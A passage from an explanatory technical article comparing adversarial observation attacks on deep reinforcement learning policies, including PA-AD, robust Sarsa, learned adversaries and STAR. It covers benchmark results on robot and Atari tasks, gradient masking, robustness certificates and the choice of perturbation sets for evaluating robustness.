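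Sun and colleagues report the strongest of 50 trained PA-AD adversaries and the strongest of 30 robust Sarsa critics, so the results reflect different amounts of effort. Picking the lowest of many noisy averages also slightly exaggerates the damage. The standard deviation for PA-AD on Ant was 872, so a 50-episode average has a standard error of about 120, much smaller than the gap of 1,708 between PA-AD and the learned adversary.

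The attacks ranked differently on Atari games. Sun and colleagues attacked a deep Q-network (DQN), a network that estimates the value of each action, while it played Pong. Each pixel could change by up to 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the network scored 21, the maximum. The learned adversary lowered the score only to 20, the action-difference attack to 15, an attack on the best action to −10, and PA-AD to −21, the minimum. On RoadRunner, the learned adversary lowered the score from 46,278 to 43,615, and PA-AD lowered it to 0.

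### Why a learned adversary can still miss

Both episode-length methods avoid a short-sighted objective, and in theory the best solution to either one's decision problem is a worst-case adversary. The learned adversary failed on Atari because its training did not find that solution. Training is a local search that adjusts the network's weights step by step using sampled episodes. Because the return is not convex in those weights, the search can settle on a weak adversary. The sampled episodes can also miss harmful sequences of observations entirely.

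To measure how much this matters on Walker2d, Sun and colleagues trained adversaries with 216 combinations of settings. With the learned adversary, only one combination reduced the policy's score to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the unattacked score of 4,472. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the combinations reduced the score below 2,000. A tester who used ordinary settings and a single run could easily have concluded that this policy was robust.

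The same problem appears in MountainCar, a task with only two state variables, where the worst-case return is nearly known. The lowest possible score is −200. After equal training, the learned adversary reached −128 and PA-AD reached −199.45. The learned adversary probably fell short because the rewards carry little information until the car succeeds or fails, so an adversary that starts from scratch has little to learn from.

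PA-AD's actor usually takes only one gradient step, and for randomised policies it solves a relaxed version of its problem, so the theoretical guarantee may not hold. Sun and colleagues say that neither method is sure to find the worst adversary in large problems.

### Newer comparisons

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran the same six attacks, with the same robots and perturbation sizes, on newly trained policies. These are their results for ordinary PPO.

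| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

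On Hopper, the two strongest attacks rank in the opposite order from before. PA-AD left the policy with a return of 823, more than ten times its return under the learned adversary and also higher than its return under robust Sarsa. If PA-AD reliably found the worst case, no other attack could lower the return by that much more.

Li and colleagues also attacked policies from four robust training methods, bringing the total to 20 policies. PA-AD gave the lowest score for ten of them, the learned adversary for seven, robust Sarsa for three, and the other three attacks for none. The gaps were often large. On Walker2d, one robustly trained policy scored 3,356 against the learned adversary and 997 against PA-AD, while another scored 426 against the learned adversary and 1,353 against PA-AD. Running only one of these attacks can therefore overstate the worst-case return threefold.

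The paper proves a convergence result for robust training, in which the policy improves against an approximate worst adversary. After K updates with a suitable step size, the average squared gradient of the worst-case return is at most

4σ√(ΔL/K) + 2L′²δ/μ.

Here σ² is the noise in the gradient estimates, Δ is the largest possible improvement, L and L′ measure how quickly gradients change, and δ is the error in the adversary. The first term vanishes as training continues, but the second remains unless the search for the adversary improves. A small gradient means training is near a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. In one simple example, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a stationary point with a low return.

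The proof assumes that the adversary's problem is locally strongly convex, with curvature at least μ. This assumption rules out separate local minima wherever it holds, so the theorem does not guarantee that an attack on a neural policy finds the worst minimum when there are several.

A second theorem in the paper supports using relative entropy as a proxy for damage. If an adversary takes small enough descent steps on the return, the damage is at least proportional to the change in the policy, up to a smaller error term. But maximising the change does not necessarily maximise the damage. In the two-state example, maximising the change raised the return, and on Walker2d the action-difference attack left PPO with a return of 4,507, compared with 336 under PA-AD.

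### When gradients mislead the attack

A policy may look robust to a gradient attack only because its gradients give the attack no useful direction. For example, suppose a controller rounds its speed reading to a whole number before acting. Almost any tiny change to the reading leaves the action the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays where it started. Yet changing the reading from 2.45 to 2.55 changes the rounded value from 2 to 3, which may change the action completely. Trying random perturbations of that size would soon reveal the weakness.

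The objection applies to several of the attacks above. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2020 that critic attacks fail when the critic gives misleading gradients, so robust Sarsa trains a smoother critic. The action-difference attack and PA-AD's actor also depend on the policy's gradients.

Sun and colleagues' tests on robustly trained Atari agents contain a likely case. One agent, RADIAL-DQN, scored 39,102 on RoadRunner without an attack. With changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, random noise reduced its score to 23,766. A 30-step gradient attack that aimed for the lowest-valued action left the score at 39,866, and another, which used momentum to push the policy away from its best action, left it at 35,598. An optimised attack should not do less harm than noise, so either its gradients or its objective must have been at fault. PA-AD, which also took 30 gradient steps but let the director choose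 the target, reduced the score to 1,366.

The learned adversary is a natural check because it uses no gradients from the policy. However, its failure to find a damaging perturbation does not establish that a policy is robust, since it found almost nothing on ordinary Atari agents even where gradient attacks worked well. Testers can also run random noise alongside every attack, start the gradient search from several observations, and increase the number of steps. If a larger permitted set of perturbations gives a clearly higher score, the search has failed, because the larger set includes every perturbation in the smaller one.

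When an attack fails, a tight enough certificate can show that the agent is robust. In the 2020 paper, one robustly trained Pong agent kept its perfect score of 21 under a 10-step attack, but none of its actions could be certified, so the attack may have failed only because the agent's gradients were misleading. A second version of the agent, trained with proven limits on the network's outputs, had every action certified on Pong, so no permitted perturbation could have changed the certified games. On BankHeist, where the certificates covered over 98 per cent of that version's actions, none of Sun and colleagues' attacks had a noticeable effect.

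### Choosing the set of observations

All these scores depend on B(s). Most papers let every number in the observation change by up to the same amount, even though the numbers measure different quantities. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error of 0.4 to one Hopper measurement at a time. The score was 3,548 without an error, 3,584 with an error in the torso's angle, and 415 with an error in the torso's angular velocity.

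The usual perturbation sets can also be unrealistic. A change of 0.0002 per pixel is enough to make the network lose every point in Pong, which shows that the network is fragile. But that change is about a twentieth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so such an image could not represent it.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) object in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* that gradient attacks treat steps in isolation and spread the disturbance evenly. In their test, a simulated four-wheeled robot had to get past hazards to a goal. An attack spread over all its sensor readings barely delayed it, but an attack with the same budget concentrated on the front readings stopped it from reaching the goal. Where the disturbance is concentrated matters when the readings share a budget. If each reading has its own limit, the adversary can perturb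 the front ones up to their limits whatever it does to the others.

Zhang and colleagues' attack, STAR, learns how to divide the disturbance among the readings, but it still takes its direction from a gradient, so misleading gradients can make it fail too. It also minimises the return plus two entropy terms, so the best solution need not be the worst adversary. They report that STAR beats existing attacks, but their theoretical conditions for a successful attack add little support. As printed, the conditions depend on the sum of the changes in the action probabilities, which is always zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

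Chen and colleagues turn the question round. They choose how much return the policy may lose, β, and look for the largest set that keeps the loss within it. The set gives each measurement its own limit, recalculated in every state:

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / mᵢ(s).

Here gᵢ is the local effect of measurement i on the policy's expected advantage, mᵢ reflects the curvature, and β determines κ. The limits are tighter for measurements to which the policy is sensitive. The exact problem is intractable because an attack changes which states the policy visits. The formula instead uses the states visited without an attack and adds a penalty for large changes in the policy to account for the difference.

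The experiments covered 48 combinations of robot, policy and β, each tested with four attacks: random noise, critic, action difference and PA-AD. The largest measured loss stayed within β in 77 per cent of the combinations and within 1.25β in 85 per cent. Some losses were much larger, such as 128 for one Hopper policy when β was 40. Setting the same limit on the perturbation of every measurement controlled the loss far less well. With a limit of 0.15 on HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO lost 321 of its 422 points of discounted return, while a robustly trained policy lost only 10 of 349.

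The 77 per cent figure is probably too favourable, because a stronger attack could push more of the losses above β. The tests left out the learned adversary, which had beaten PA-AD on several policies in the 2025 comparison. The paper proves a limit on how far the loss can exceed β, but for its PPO policy on Hopper that limit is above 3 million, even if no action's advantage exceeds 1.

Discounting also hides some of the damage. At β = 40, the largest loss for a robustly trained Hopper policy was 31 in discounted return, well within the tolerance, but under PA-AD its undiscounted score fell from 3,203 to 1,198. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, so a robot that falls late in the episode loses little discounted return.

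The resulting limits describe which errors a policy can probably tolerate, not which errors a real sensor makes. Someone deciding whether to use a robot would still need to measure its sensors' errors and set B(s) from those measurements, including any tendency for errors to occur together, which Chen and colleagues leave for later work.
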